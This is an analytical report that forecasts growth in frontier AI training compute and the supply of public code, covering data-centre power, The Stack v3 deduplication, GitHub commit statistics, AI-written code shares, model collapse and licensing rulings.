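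Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at these four large cloud companies has recently grown about 70% a year. If that rate continued from 2026 to 2031, they would be spending roughly $10 trillion a year, close to a third of current US GDP, so growth will almost certainly slow before then.

Training runs can grow faster than total investment for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in *AI in 2030* that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed AI computing power, so that share could grow at most 40-fold. If runs grow 5 times a year and installed capacity 2.3 times, as the report projected, one run would need every AI chip in the world after 4.7 years. If capacity instead triples every year, as it did in 2025, this would take about seven years. Developers also need chips for other work, so runs will reach their limit sooner.

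Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about whole companies in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow a third faster than the industry, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, for their computing power to grow 4 times a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips.

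Across the industry, spending grows 1.7 times a year and price-performance grows 1.49 times. Together these multiply to 2.5, which matches Epoch AI's figure for yearly growth in the computing power of chips sold. Cheaper chips account for 43% of that growth. As frontier training runs use up their room to expand, their growth will slow towards the industry's rate, and the share that comes from cheaper chips will rise from about a quarter towards two-fifths or more.

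### Chips and electricity

Companies with the money to buy chips can't always get them on time. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply and that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late. In *There’s not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting capacity to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have already determined much of the capacity that will be available in 2028.

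The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. A two-month run on all of Hyperion, at 30% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would use about 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eleven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need about eighteen such sites for the same two months, or nine if the developer used 8-bit numbers throughout. Developers would have to spread a run of that size over several sites, and they have already begun to train in more than one data centre at once.

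Electricity may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI found that the power demand of frontier runs was growing by a factor of 2.1 a year and would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Forecasts for the whole sector show much slower growth. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030 and that use by AI-focused ones will triple. Enlit World reports that the total will rise from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3% of world electricity. The property firm JLL expects data-centre capacity to grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*. On those figures, a single 10-gigawatt run would use a twentieth of the world's capacity.

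The IEA and Epoch AI projections conflict. The IEA projects that electricity use will triple in five years, or grow about 25% a year. OpenAI's computing power per watt rose by roughly a third a year between 2023 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. If other companies kept up that pace, the electricity in the IEA projection would support about 13 times as much AI computing after five years. *AI in 2030* has installed capacity growing 2.3 times a year, which would make it 64 times as large over the same period. Either chip efficiency will have to improve much faster, or one of the projections is wrong.

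Conditions vary by region, and the US has some of the tightest grids. The consulting firm ICF found that PJM and ERCOT, which run the grids for much of the eastern US and most of Texas, have no spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027 (Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres could use about 11.8% of US electricity by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Developers can get around a full grid with their own gas turbines, or with solar panels and batteries, but this costs more, so each dollar buys less computing.

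### How laboratories divide their computing

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a small part of a laboratory's budget. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, when that total was about $5 billion. It was 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released. Final runs' share of the FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less fully.

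Serving users takes another large part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and development and running models for customers. *AI in 2030* put the share for running models at 60% to 80%, based on reported figures for several large developers. If OpenAI's final runs still take a tenth of the research and development half, they account for 5% of all its computing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so at that share its final runs would cost around $2.5 billion in total.

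With shares this small, a laboratory can quickly change the size of its training runs by reallocating spending. Raising the final runs' share of research computing from 10% to 20% doubles their compute at once, while cheaper chips take 1.7 years to do the same. A laboratory can also make its runs smaller. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion a year. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The fivefold trend describes the largest runs, but the best code model in a given year may come from a smaller one.

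## Counting public code and its growth

A laboratory can buy more training compute or take it from other work, but it can only collect public code that other people have put online. This half of the forecast therefore depends on how much public code exists and how fast it is growing, and nobody has a complete count.

The best available measurement comes from The Stack, a series of open datasets for training code models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released the newest version, *The Stack v3*, in July 2026. It covers GitHub as of August 2025. The company published the rules it used at each step of building the dataset, and those rules affect the final number more than the growth of public code does.

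### From repositories to tokens

The team first compiled a list of repositories from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code that the French research institute Inria launched with UNESCO.

A crawler downloaded the current files from each repository's default branch (the main line of a project), without its history. It skipped forks (copies of other repositories) unless at least five users had starred them. By 7 August 2025, it had taken snapshots of 224 million repositories, which listed 43.9 billion files.

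Most of those files added nothing to the dataset. The crawler did not capture the contents of 13.5 billion, which were links, files larger than 5 MB, or binary files such as images. Another 14.8 billion were text files whose language the software could not recognise. Many of the remaining 15.6 billion entries were identical, so the team stored each distinct text once.

The team then filtered the code by licence. A program searched files with names such as LICENSE or README and applied any licence it found to every file in the same folder and its subfolders. The team kept code with no licence and code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. It removed the rest, including code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require modified versions to carry the same terms. Hugging Face calls the remaining 113.7 TB the full corpus, but it is smaller than the stock of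 public code as defined here, since anyone can also download copyleft code and code on sites other than GitHub.

Removing near-duplicates reduced the 113.7 TB to 99.3 TB. Quality filters then reduced it to 15.9 TB, which was about 85% of the total reduction. The filters removed program-generated files, files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters were letters, and files with very long lines or more than 100,000 lines. The team also limited XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript to a fixed number of bytes each. Finally, it replaced names, passwords and similar details with placeholders.

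The result is about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, at 3.2 bytes per token. That is a hundred times the size of the 159 GB of Python files that remained for Codex in 2020. The total depends partly on the fixed limits chosen for four large languages, since higher limits would have produced more tokens from the same crawl.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Programmers often copy code, so many public files are duplicates. *The Stack*, the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name, reports that a crawler downloaded 51.76 billion files for the first version, of which only 5.28 billion were unique. In all the paper's experiments, which trained small models on Python, removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies improved results.

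Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short fingerprint of each file and looks for matches. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, though, so near-duplicates need a measure of similarity. The usual method breaks each file into overlapping runs of five words or symbols, called 5-grams, and ignores their order. The similarity of files A and B is the number of distinct 5-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

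J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the Jaccard similarity. A file of 200 words has 196 5-grams. If they are all different, replacing one word in the middle changes five of them. The old and new versions then share 191 of the 201 that appear in either one, so J = 0.95. Six replacements spread well apart bring J to 0.73, and a seventh brings it just below 0.70. Hugging Face set its threshold at 0.7, so it would treat the version with six changes as a duplicate and the version with seven as a separate file.

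Calculating J directly for billions of files would take far too long, so MinHash replaces each file with a short signature. A hash function assigns every 5-gram a fixed, effectively random number, and the program records the lowest number among each file's 5-grams. Across two files combined, every distinct 5-gram is equally likely to have the lowest number. The two files have the same minimum only if that 5-gram occurs in both, which happens with probability J. The Stack v3 repeats this 256 times with different numberings. The share of minimums that match estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/256), or about 0.03 at the threshold.

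There are still too many pairs to compare. The 3.28 billion unique files in The Stack v2 form more than 5 × 10¹⁸ of them. A technique called locality-sensitive hashing splits each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares only files that agree on an entire band. Two files become a candidate pair with probability

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

Dividing the 256 numbers into 32 bands of 8, for example, gives a probability of almost 100% at J = 0.9, 85% at J = 0.7 and 0.2% at J = 0.3. The program therefore never examines most pairs of unrelated files.

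Matching pairs then form clusters. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even when A and C have much less in common. A long chain can group files that are not near-duplicates, so for v3 Hugging Face added a similarity check after clustering. It kept the file from each cluster whose repository had the most stars, and used forks, licence and age to break ties.

### Why the training set grew ninefold

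The table compares the three versions, using Hugging Face's figures for sizes and languages. The v1 repository count covers the crawl before licence filtering.

| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the code | 2022 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| Source | GitHub crawl | Software Heritage | GitHub crawl |
| Repositories | 137 million | 104 million | 224 million |
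| Licences kept | Permissive | Permissive or none | Permissive or none |
| Full dataset | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-deduplication | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | 2.0 TB, about 550 billion tokens | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |

The full dataset grew tenfold between v1 and v2, mainly because v2 included code without a licence. Before licence filtering, the v1 crawl held 92.36 TB, more than all of v2. The first release of v1 held 3.1 TB in 30 languages, and v1 roughly doubled in size as its makers added more languages.

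The training set grew 8.9-fold in the 23 months between v2 and v3, or about threefold a year. Splitting the increase by stage gives a much lower growth rate for public code itself.

| Stage | v2 | v3 | Effect on token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the full dataset | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB | × 1.68 |
| Share kept after near-deduplication | 48% | 87% | × 1.84 |
| Share of that kept by the filters | 6.2% | 16% | × 2.57 |
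| Bytes per token | 3.6 | 3.2 | × 1.12 |

The four factors multiply to 8.9. On a logarithmic scale, the larger dataset accounts for 24% of the increase, and changes in processing account for the rest.

Near-deduplication probably removed less from v3 because the new check kept files that differed from being removed as part of long chains, and because the crawler had already skipped most forks, which are full of slightly edited copies. The change at the filtering stage is harder to explain, because Hugging Face describes the filters as those used for v2 with updated lists of languages. The filters may have run on a different mix of files, or the 2.0 TB given for v2 may cover a narrower selection.

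The token count for v2 is uncertain. BigCode, the research collaboration that built v2, gives about 900 billion tokens in *The Stack v2*, whereas Hugging Face's comparison gives about 550 billion. If 900 billion tokens came from 2.0 TB, each would average only 2.2 bytes, well below the usual three, so the higher figure probably includes more text. StarCoder2, the model that BigCode trained on v2, was also trained on bug reports, documentation and other material that v3 leaves out. BigCode also published v2 in several forms, including one limited to 17 languages, and later removed repositories whose owners had opted out. From 900 billion tokens, the increase to v3 would be 5.4-fold instead of 8.9-fold.

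The size of the full dataset is a better basis for measuring growth. The code in v2 dates from 6 September 2023 and the code in v3 from 7 August 2025, which is 1.92 years later:

(113.7 / 67.5)^(1/1.92) − 1 = 31% a year

The 31% estimate still compares two methods of collection. The number of repositories rose by 49% a year between v2 and v3, far faster than GitHub's own count of public repositories, so v3 must include many that v2 missed. That makes 31% too high. The file-size limit, which fell from 10 MB in v2 to 5 MB in v3, lowers the estimate. Comparing the unfiltered v1 crawl with v3 gives growth of only about 7% a year over roughly three years, which is too low because the v1 crawl still contained copyleft code.

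### Archives and repositories

Software Heritage also covers code outside GitHub, which makes its archive useful as a second measure of the stock. It is only partly independent of The Stack, because BigCode took all of v2 from it and Hugging Face used it to find repositories for v3. The archive also keeps each project's history, including old versions of edited files, so the number of archived files can rise while the amount of code in current use stays the same.

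GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), counts 395 million public repositories, up 20% from 330 million a year earlier. The report also gives the increase as 72 million, which would be 22%. Private repositories grew faster, by 33%.

The number of repositories in The Stack v3 is 57% of GitHub's count of public repositories. Skipped forks probably explain much of the gap. A repository count also doesn't measure size, since a student's first exercise and a large operating system each count as one. The average repository in The Stack shrank from about 650 KB in v2 to 510 KB in v3. Part of that decline may come from small projects that v2 missed, but if new projects are smaller than old ones, the stock of code is growing more slowly than the number of repositories.

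### Pushes and commits

GitHub's most dramatic figures measure activity. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, and a push uploads one or more commits to GitHub. A contribution is a broader unit that also includes actions such as opening a bug report or reviewing someone's code. GitHub has published several inconsistent totals for these units.

| Total | Period | Unit | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
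| 986 million | 2025 report | Pushes, also described as commits | Not specified |
| About 5 billion | 2025 | Commits sent and received, without automated activity | Public |
| 12.9 billion | Year to September 2025 | Commits | Public and private |
| 34.3 billion | Year to September 2026 | Commits | Public and private |
| 17.9 billion | Year to September 2026 | Pushes | Public and private |
| 2.5 billion | Year to September 2026 | Contributions | Public |

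The "nearly 1 billion commits" that GitHub reported for 2025 were pushes. Its report gives an average of 82.19 million pushes a month, or 986 million for the year. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses the number for pushes in its title and for commits in its text.

That confusion does not explain the whole gap. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports 12.9 billion commits for the year to September 2025. If 986 million pushes had carried all of those commits, each push would have averaged about 13. The average the following year was 1.9, so the older push count must have covered a narrower set of activity. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub recalculated its 2024 and 2025 push totals using new definitions before comparing them with 2026.

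Mixing the series overstates growth. In April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer compared 1 billion commits in 2025 with a current rate of 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) repeated the comparison in its headline. However, the 1 billion figure counted pushes, under the old definition. Commits grew 2.7-fold over the reporting year, based on the figures Rojas reports from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026).

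The monthly figures for 2026 also conflict. In August, after an outage, GitHub said that monthly commits had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. In October it reported 7.38 billion for September. Subtracting September from the yearly total leaves 26.9 billion commits for the previous eleven months. Even if every month through April had matched April's 1.4 billion and every month from May to August had reached 2.9 billion, those eleven months would total only 21.4 billion. GitHub was probably counting more kinds of activity in October than it had in August.

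Reports differ even on the size of the September increase. Hüber, in *GitHub*, puts it at fivefold over a year, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* puts it at sixfold.

A separate series goes back further and covers only public projects. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) reports growth from about 1.7 billion commits in 2019 to nearly 5 billion in 2025, or about 19% a year. Xu works at GitHub, and the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, published the article. The series sums the commits that each country's projects send and receive, so it may count some commits twice. Any double counting affects the total more than the growth rate, provided the overlap stays about the same.

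### Why commits do not measure new code

A commit can add a thousand lines, correct a spelling mistake or delete a folder. If a programmer writes a function and revises it nine times, GitHub may record ten commits, while a snapshot of the project contains one function. A team that saves its work twice as often also doubles its commits without writing any more code, and GitHub noted in its article on the 986 million pushes that smaller and more frequent commits were becoming normal.

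AI agents have made this problem worse. Among repositories created in the 2026 reporting year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub treats this as a correlation, since people may use agents mainly on their busiest projects. The figure also does not show that the repositories with agent configuration files contained eight times as much code.

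Anyone collecting public code also cannot access most of the activity. In the 2025 report, private repositories received 81.5% of all contributions. GitHub added 160 petabytes of storage in 2026, according to Hüber, about 1,400 times the size of The Stack v3's full dataset. But private projects, histories, binary files and backup copies can all fill that space without adding to the stock of public code.

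Public contributions, the most relevant of GitHub's activity measures, rose from 1.12 billion to 2.5 billion in the 2026 reporting year, after growing by only 13% the year before. Activity in public projects has clearly accelerated too, though this measure includes discussion and reviews as well as code.

### A range for annual growth

The evidence suggests that the stock of public code grew by roughly 20% to 30% a year up to August 2025. The number of public repositories grew by about 20% in the last of those years. Commits grew by 19% a year, which, if sustained for long enough, would make the stock grow at the same rate, provided each commit adds a constant amount of code. The Stack's 31% growth probably includes some growth in coverage. A central estimate of 25% allows for errors in both directions.

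The surge in 2026 need not raise that rate much over five years. At 25% annual growth, a fifth of the stock is less than a year old, so if the stock in August 2025 is indexed to 100, the previous year added 20. Public contributions then rose 2.2-fold. If new code rose in proportion, the next year would add about 45, or about 45% growth.

If additions then stayed at 45 a year, the stock would reach about 323 after five years, an average growth rate of 26% a year. After a permanent doubling of activity, percentage growth jumps once and then declines as the stock gets larger. If additions instead kept growing by 20% a year from their new level, the stock would reach about 432, an average growth rate of 34% a year. Both cases are generous, because they assume that a contribution in 2026 added as much new code as one in 2025, despite the trend towards smaller commits.

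A reasonable estimate is that public code will grow by 25% a year through the end of 2031, within a range of 15% to 35%. The low end allows for the possibility that new repositories are smaller than old ones and that much of the new activity is revision. The high end requires that the jump in 2026 was mostly new code and that further growth follows it.

| Growth per year | Five-year multiple | Doublings | Training tokens at the end of 2031 under v3's rules |
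|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 12 trillion |
| 25% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 20 trillion |
| 35% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 33 trillion |

The last column starts from v3's 4.9 trillion tokens in August 2025, so it covers about 6.4 years of growth. Over five years, the stock of public code will probably grow less than computing per dollar, which was estimated to grow by a factor of 4 to 7.5. The projection also assumes that the rules for selecting code stay the same. Between v2 and v3, changes in processing alone multiplied the number of training tokens by 5.3, more than five years of growth would even at the high end of the range.

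## Judging how much new public code is fit for training

The estimate of 25% annual growth counts every new file alike, but many of those files are useless for training. A file adds something only if it is not a copy of code already in the collection, it works, it shows something the model has not learned, and the developer may lawfully use it. The useful part of the growth is then

useful tokens = new tokens × share not copied × share that works × share new to the model × share the developer may use

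where each share covers only the files that passed the earlier checks. If four-fifths of the tokens pass each check, 41% remain.

The share of new code that is copied is easier to measure than the share that works. MinHash finds most copies, but many public files come without tests, and The Stack's filters check only surface features such as line length. The model's own error gives a rough measure of novelty. When the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push only a fiftieth as strong as one with a probability of 0.5. But a high error doesn't prove that a file is valuable, since a random password is also hard to predict and teaches the model nothing useful.

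Code from another AI model can work and still fail the novelty check, because similar models tend to assign high probability to the same code. The value of new public code therefore depends partly on how much of it AI writes.

### How much new code AI writes

GitHub's own figure is the highest. In September 2026, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests, up from 17% in March, EconoTimes reported. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Agents drafted 110 million of them in September, about six times as many as in March. By these numbers, pull requests started by people also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those probably contain AI-written code too, since programmers can paste in a chatbot's answer.

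GitHub's totals generally include private projects, which nobody else can train on. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) tracks a sample of public pull requests and counts those that carry an agent's mark. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counts pull requests with agents as co-authors in a million important open-source repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for traces of AI in about 2,100 repositories, most of them from AI developers.

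All these methods miss code that carries no mark, and searching for only one kind of mark can also miss most marked code. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags on authors' names and configuration files. Searching for the bot account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits. Adding message signatures raised the total to 850,157, thirty times as many. Among 495 detections checked by hand, bot-account matches were always right, and name-tag matches were right 79% to 87% of the time. Even the combined total is a minimum, because some agents leave no trace in commits. An earlier count based on pull requests had found OpenAI's Codex agent in 84,704 repositories, and the commit search recovered only 37 of them.

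In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) tried to detect AI-written code from the code itself. They collected Python functions that people had written, mostly from 2018, before capable code models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Given one function of each kind, it picked out the AI-written one 96.4% of the time. It found almost no AI-written code in 2020, which suggests few false alarms, but it may do worse on functions that a person and a model wrote together.

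| Source | What it counts | AI share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, reported by EconoTimes | Pull requests started by agents, public and private | over 40% | September 2026 |
| Amplifying | Agent-marked pull requests, public sample | 32.5% | September 2026 |
| *Comprehension Audits* | Pull requests with traces of AI, mostly at AI developers | 17% | Mid-2026 |
| AI World | Pull requests with agents as co-authors | 10% | May 2026 |
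| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits with traces of AI, in projects with at least one | 6.7% | March 2026 |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions by US programmers | 30.1% | December 2024 |

The oldest figure is among the highest because the classifier also catches code from autocompletion and chatbots. AI use has grown a great deal since 2024, so AI probably writes at least a third of new public code in late 2026 and could write more than half. No study has measured this share directly. Many small projects don't use pull requests, and the average size of AI changes is uncertain.

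### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces it mainly to sampling. Suppose one function in a million uses a rare technique, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. If a developer draws a million functions from the model, the chance that none uses the technique is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. A new model trained only on a sample without the technique can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare techniques disappear first, and after many generations the output can shrink to a few common patterns.

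The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue short passages from them, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Later generations did worse on real articles and produced some kinds of text that the first model almost never would have. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set.

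Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues soon replied, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), that most earlier experiments replaced the old data in every generation, whereas new text on the internet adds to what is already there. They trained small language models on children's stories both ways. The error rose with each generation when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the originals. The larger dataset explained only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

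They also analysed a simple linear model. Taking the first model's error as 1, the error after n generations is roughly

- n, if each generation's data replaces the last;
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if the dataset grows but contains only the latest model's output;
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if generated data joins the original data.

After ten generations these come to 10, 2.9 and 1.55. The last sum never exceeds 1.65, however long the process continues.

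An error that stays below a limit can still be higher than it would be without generated data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulated generated data produced a worse model than real data alone. In the image experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, error continued to rise slowly even when they kept the original images. The original stories in their story experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not from people.

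*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more alarming theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. Public code passed that level years ago, yet code models have kept getting better. This progress doesn't disprove the theorem, because developers also filter their data and train on other material, but it suggests that the theorem's conditions don't match how they build code models.

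New public code mostly adds to old code rather than replacing it. At 25% annual growth, about a third of the code available at the end of 2031 already exists. If AI writes half of the rest, its additions will make up about a third of the total, and if it writes 90%, about 60%. Generated code could still replace human code in training data if snapshots include only the current version of each file, as the crawl for The Stack v3 did. When an agent rewrites an old file, the next snapshot would then contain only the new version. Model developers can avoid this by keeping older snapshots.

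### Why tests make code different from prose

A computer can run a program and check the result, which it can't do with an essay. Suppose a model writes correct programs 30% of the time, and a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of the faulty ones. The share of passing programs that are correct is then

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 90%

The tests bring in information that the model did not supply. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, give the general rule. If a model writes program c with probability p(c), and a check accepts it with probability r(c), the accepted programs follow

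q(c) = p(c) × r(c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the check accepts everything the model is likely to write at the same rate, r cancels out and the filter does nothing. This can happen when a model reviews its own code, because it may approve the same mistakes it makes.

Song and colleagues tested this on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model generated code, a filter chose 5,000 samples, and the researchers trained the next model on them. Every model ended below its starting score, whatever the filter. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B began by solving 37.2% of the problems in HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. After five rounds it solved 4.3% with no filter, 9.8% when the filter required code to compile, and 12.2% when the model scored its own samples. None of the filters was best in every case. On MBPP+, another set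 of Python problems, StarCoder2-3B did better without a filter than with either of the two reported alternatives.

None of the filters behind these discouraging results tested whether a program solved its task. Among accepted Qwen samples, the share that ran rose from 33% to 90% when code was required to compile, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. The models also trained on their own output without fresh human code, the setting where collapse is most likely. The experiment shows what can happen without correctness tests or fresh human code, and public code in well-run projects has both.

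Human review, another check on code in those projects, is becoming less common. In the repositories that *Comprehension Audits* covers, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author fell. It dropped below 30% for contributors who run fleets of agents. In a fixed group of active repositories it fell less, to a median of 40%. AI developers adopt new tools early, so the decline may be smaller elsewhere.

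### Quality and survival of AI-written code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic code checkers, run before and after 302,600 AI-written commits in popular GitHub projects, found 484,366 new problems. About 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the tracked problems were still there in the latest version. The counts cover only AI commits, so they don't show whether people would have done better.

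Studies that compare AI and human code are more favourable. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified AI-written code from comments where programmers said they had used AI. They matched each piece with older human code of similar size from the same repository. A manual check confirmed the label for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. Security and quality software raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code, though the rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal. Duplicated lines made up 14% of the AI code and 28% of the human code, which counts against the idea that AI mostly adds copies. However, measures of duplicated text can miss functions that follow the same pattern in different words, so they are weak evidence about the loss of variety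 that model collapse involves.

Evidence on how much AI-written code projects keep is mixed but not alarming. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from accepted pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. With each pull request weighted equally, later commits had changed or deleted 24% of the lines from supervised assistants such as Copilot and Codex, 38% of those from the more autonomous agent Devin, and 34.5% of human lines. With each line weighted equally, the differences were not statistically significant. The authorship labels were also imperfect, since people had made some or all of the important changes in 28% of a sample of the agents' pull requests.

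Other measures give mixed results. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, but they reversed a higher share of commits by the agent OpenHands than of human ones. Mao and colleagues found that files with AI-written code needed more follow-up changes within 90 days. Their data came largely from people using chatbots, while Rahman and colleagues studied agents, which may explain part of the disagreement.

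AI-written code in maintained projects therefore seems about as clean as human code, and projects keep most of it for at least several months. That is good evidence that much of it works and is not copied. The evidence is weaker for the many small repositories where nobody reviews or revises anything and a line can survive simply because its author has left.

Evidence on novelty remains weak, because none of these quality studies involved training a model on the code examined. As models improve, they probably learn less from code written by older models. Human decisions can still add information, such as which problems people chose to solve, which proposals they accepted and what they later changed. A developer who keeps records of these decisions with the code can use AI-written projects as a filtered history of what worked.

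This uncertainty lowers the estimated growth rate of useful code. If the stock in August 2025 is again indexed to 100, the previous year added 20. If people keep adding 20 a year and a developer discards everything AI adds beyond that, the stock doubles in five years, growing about 15% a year. If AI had already written 30% of those 20, people wrote only 14, and human-written code grows about 11% a year. If AI-written code is as useful as human code, the useful stock grows at the original 25% a year. A range of 10% to 25% seems reasonable, with a central estimate of 18%, which would slightly more than double the useful stock in five years. The low end assumes that people don't write much less code by hand as agents take over.

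### Licences and court rulings

The legal position in the United States is still unsettled. The best-known case about public code began in 2022, when programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. They said Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without their names or licence terms, which broke a law against removing copyright information. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. It held that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, so it does not remove the information from an existing copy.

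The ruling is narrow and leaves open whether training on public code infringes copyright, because the remaining lawsuit contains no ordinary claim of copyright infringement. The court refused to consider the programmers' further argument that the companies removed copyright information from the code they used for training. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that the programmers had not raised this argument clearly enough earlier. Two claims for breach of contract were outside the appeal. Mullin (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision as a win for programmers and internet users.

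A stricter licensing rule could reduce the supply of code by far more than several years of growth would add. Keeping only permissively licensed code cut the first version of The Stack to about 7% of its original crawl. Even permissive licences usually require credit to the author, which a model's output may omit. Developers can train at least small models on openly licensed material alone. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens of text and code, all either free of copyright or under open licences. Two small models trained on it performed about as well as others of the same size.

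Opt-outs have had less effect on code so far. BigCode removed repositories at their owners' request, but this doesn't change models that developers have already trained. Restrictions on websites have spread further. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web text. These restrictions matter for code models, which also learn from documentation and tutorials.

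### Closed contributions and fewer public answers

Some open-source maintainers receive more proposed changes than they can review. GitHub now lets projects cap how many pull requests some users can have open at once, according to GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026). Such limits slow the growth of public code slightly, but anyone can still download the projects' code, and more selective maintainers may accept better code. A project that becomes private is a bigger loss, because crawlers can no longer collect its new code.

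*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that AI also weakens the reasons for sharing code. Many open-source authors benefit when users read their documentation, report bugs and get to know their work. When an agent chooses and installs the software, the user may never visit the project. The argument is plausible, but any such effect had not yet stopped the number of public repositories from rising in 2025.

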